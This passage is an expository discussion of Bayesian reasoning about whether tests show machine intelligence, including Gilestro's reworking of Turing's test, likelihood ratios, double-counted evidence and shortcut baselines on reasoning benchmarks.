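The man might reply that a model trained on so much text would pass whether or not it thinks. The two likelihoods are then equal, so he multiplies his odds by 1 and stays at 10 percent, even after a hundred such tests. Equal likelihoods are sometimes correct. A heartbeat is no more likely in a thinking machine than in any other machine, so finding one should not change his odds. But if he gives equal likelihoods to every result that anyone could obtain, whether from the model's behaviour or its internal workings, he has assumed from the start that nothing could change his mind. Gilestro makes the same point about an "essence" of intelligence that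 has no effect on behaviour or mechanism.

His colleague could make the opposite mistake by counting the same evidence several times. If the model passed two independent tests, each of which a thinker was five times as likely to pass, the odds would become 25 to 9, or about 74 percent. After three, they would be 125 to 9, or about 93 percent. But if the second test is just the counter game with different colours, perhaps 95 percent of the thinkers that passed the first test would pass it, and 90 percent of the other systems that did. The second pass then multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06, which raises the probability from 36 to 37 percent. Likewise, a thousand questions in one format may add little more evidence than one question if a single trick answers most of them.

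### Gilestro's Bayesian reading of Turing

Gilestro proposes to rebuild Turing's test along these lines. Turing considered only behaviour, because in 1950 nobody could predict what mechanisms a thinking machine would have. Researchers can now look inside a model, so Gilestro wants evidence about its mechanism to count openly too. Otherwise, he says, people will ignore the mechanism when they are impressed and bring it up when they are not. He would use what we know of a system's design, training and inner workings to set the prior probability that it is intelligent, then raise or lower that probability based on its behaviour.

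Later in the paper he treats behaviour and mechanism together as the evidence. The two versions agree as long as the mechanism is counted only once, in either the prior or the evidence.

The more serious objection is that he never says how likely the behaviour would be if the system were *not* intelligent. He describes the result as the product of the prior and the likelihood of the behaviour given intelligence. Suppose the prior is 10 percent and an intelligent system would behave this way 90 percent of the time. The product is 0.09. If an unintelligent system would do so 18 percent of the time, the probability of intelligence is

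0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9 × 0.18) ≈ 36%.

If an unintelligent system would also behave this way 90 percent of the time, the product is still 0.09, but the probability stays at 10 percent. Gilestro's formula is not wrong, because it states only what the answer is proportional to. Completing the calculation requires knowing how often an unintelligent system would behave this way, and he and the sceptics disagree about that number. Schwitzgebel and Pober's mimicry argument is, in effect, that the number is high for any machine that learned by imitating people.

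The colleagues can estimate it roughly by building systems that do not reason and scoring them. A rule that only looks for clues in the wording gets 79.6 percent on *JustLogic*, so a score of 80 percent there is weak evidence of reasoning. A trick that won 69 of the 70 games in DiG-bench would have to work under dozens of different sets of rules, and such a trick is much harder to imagine.
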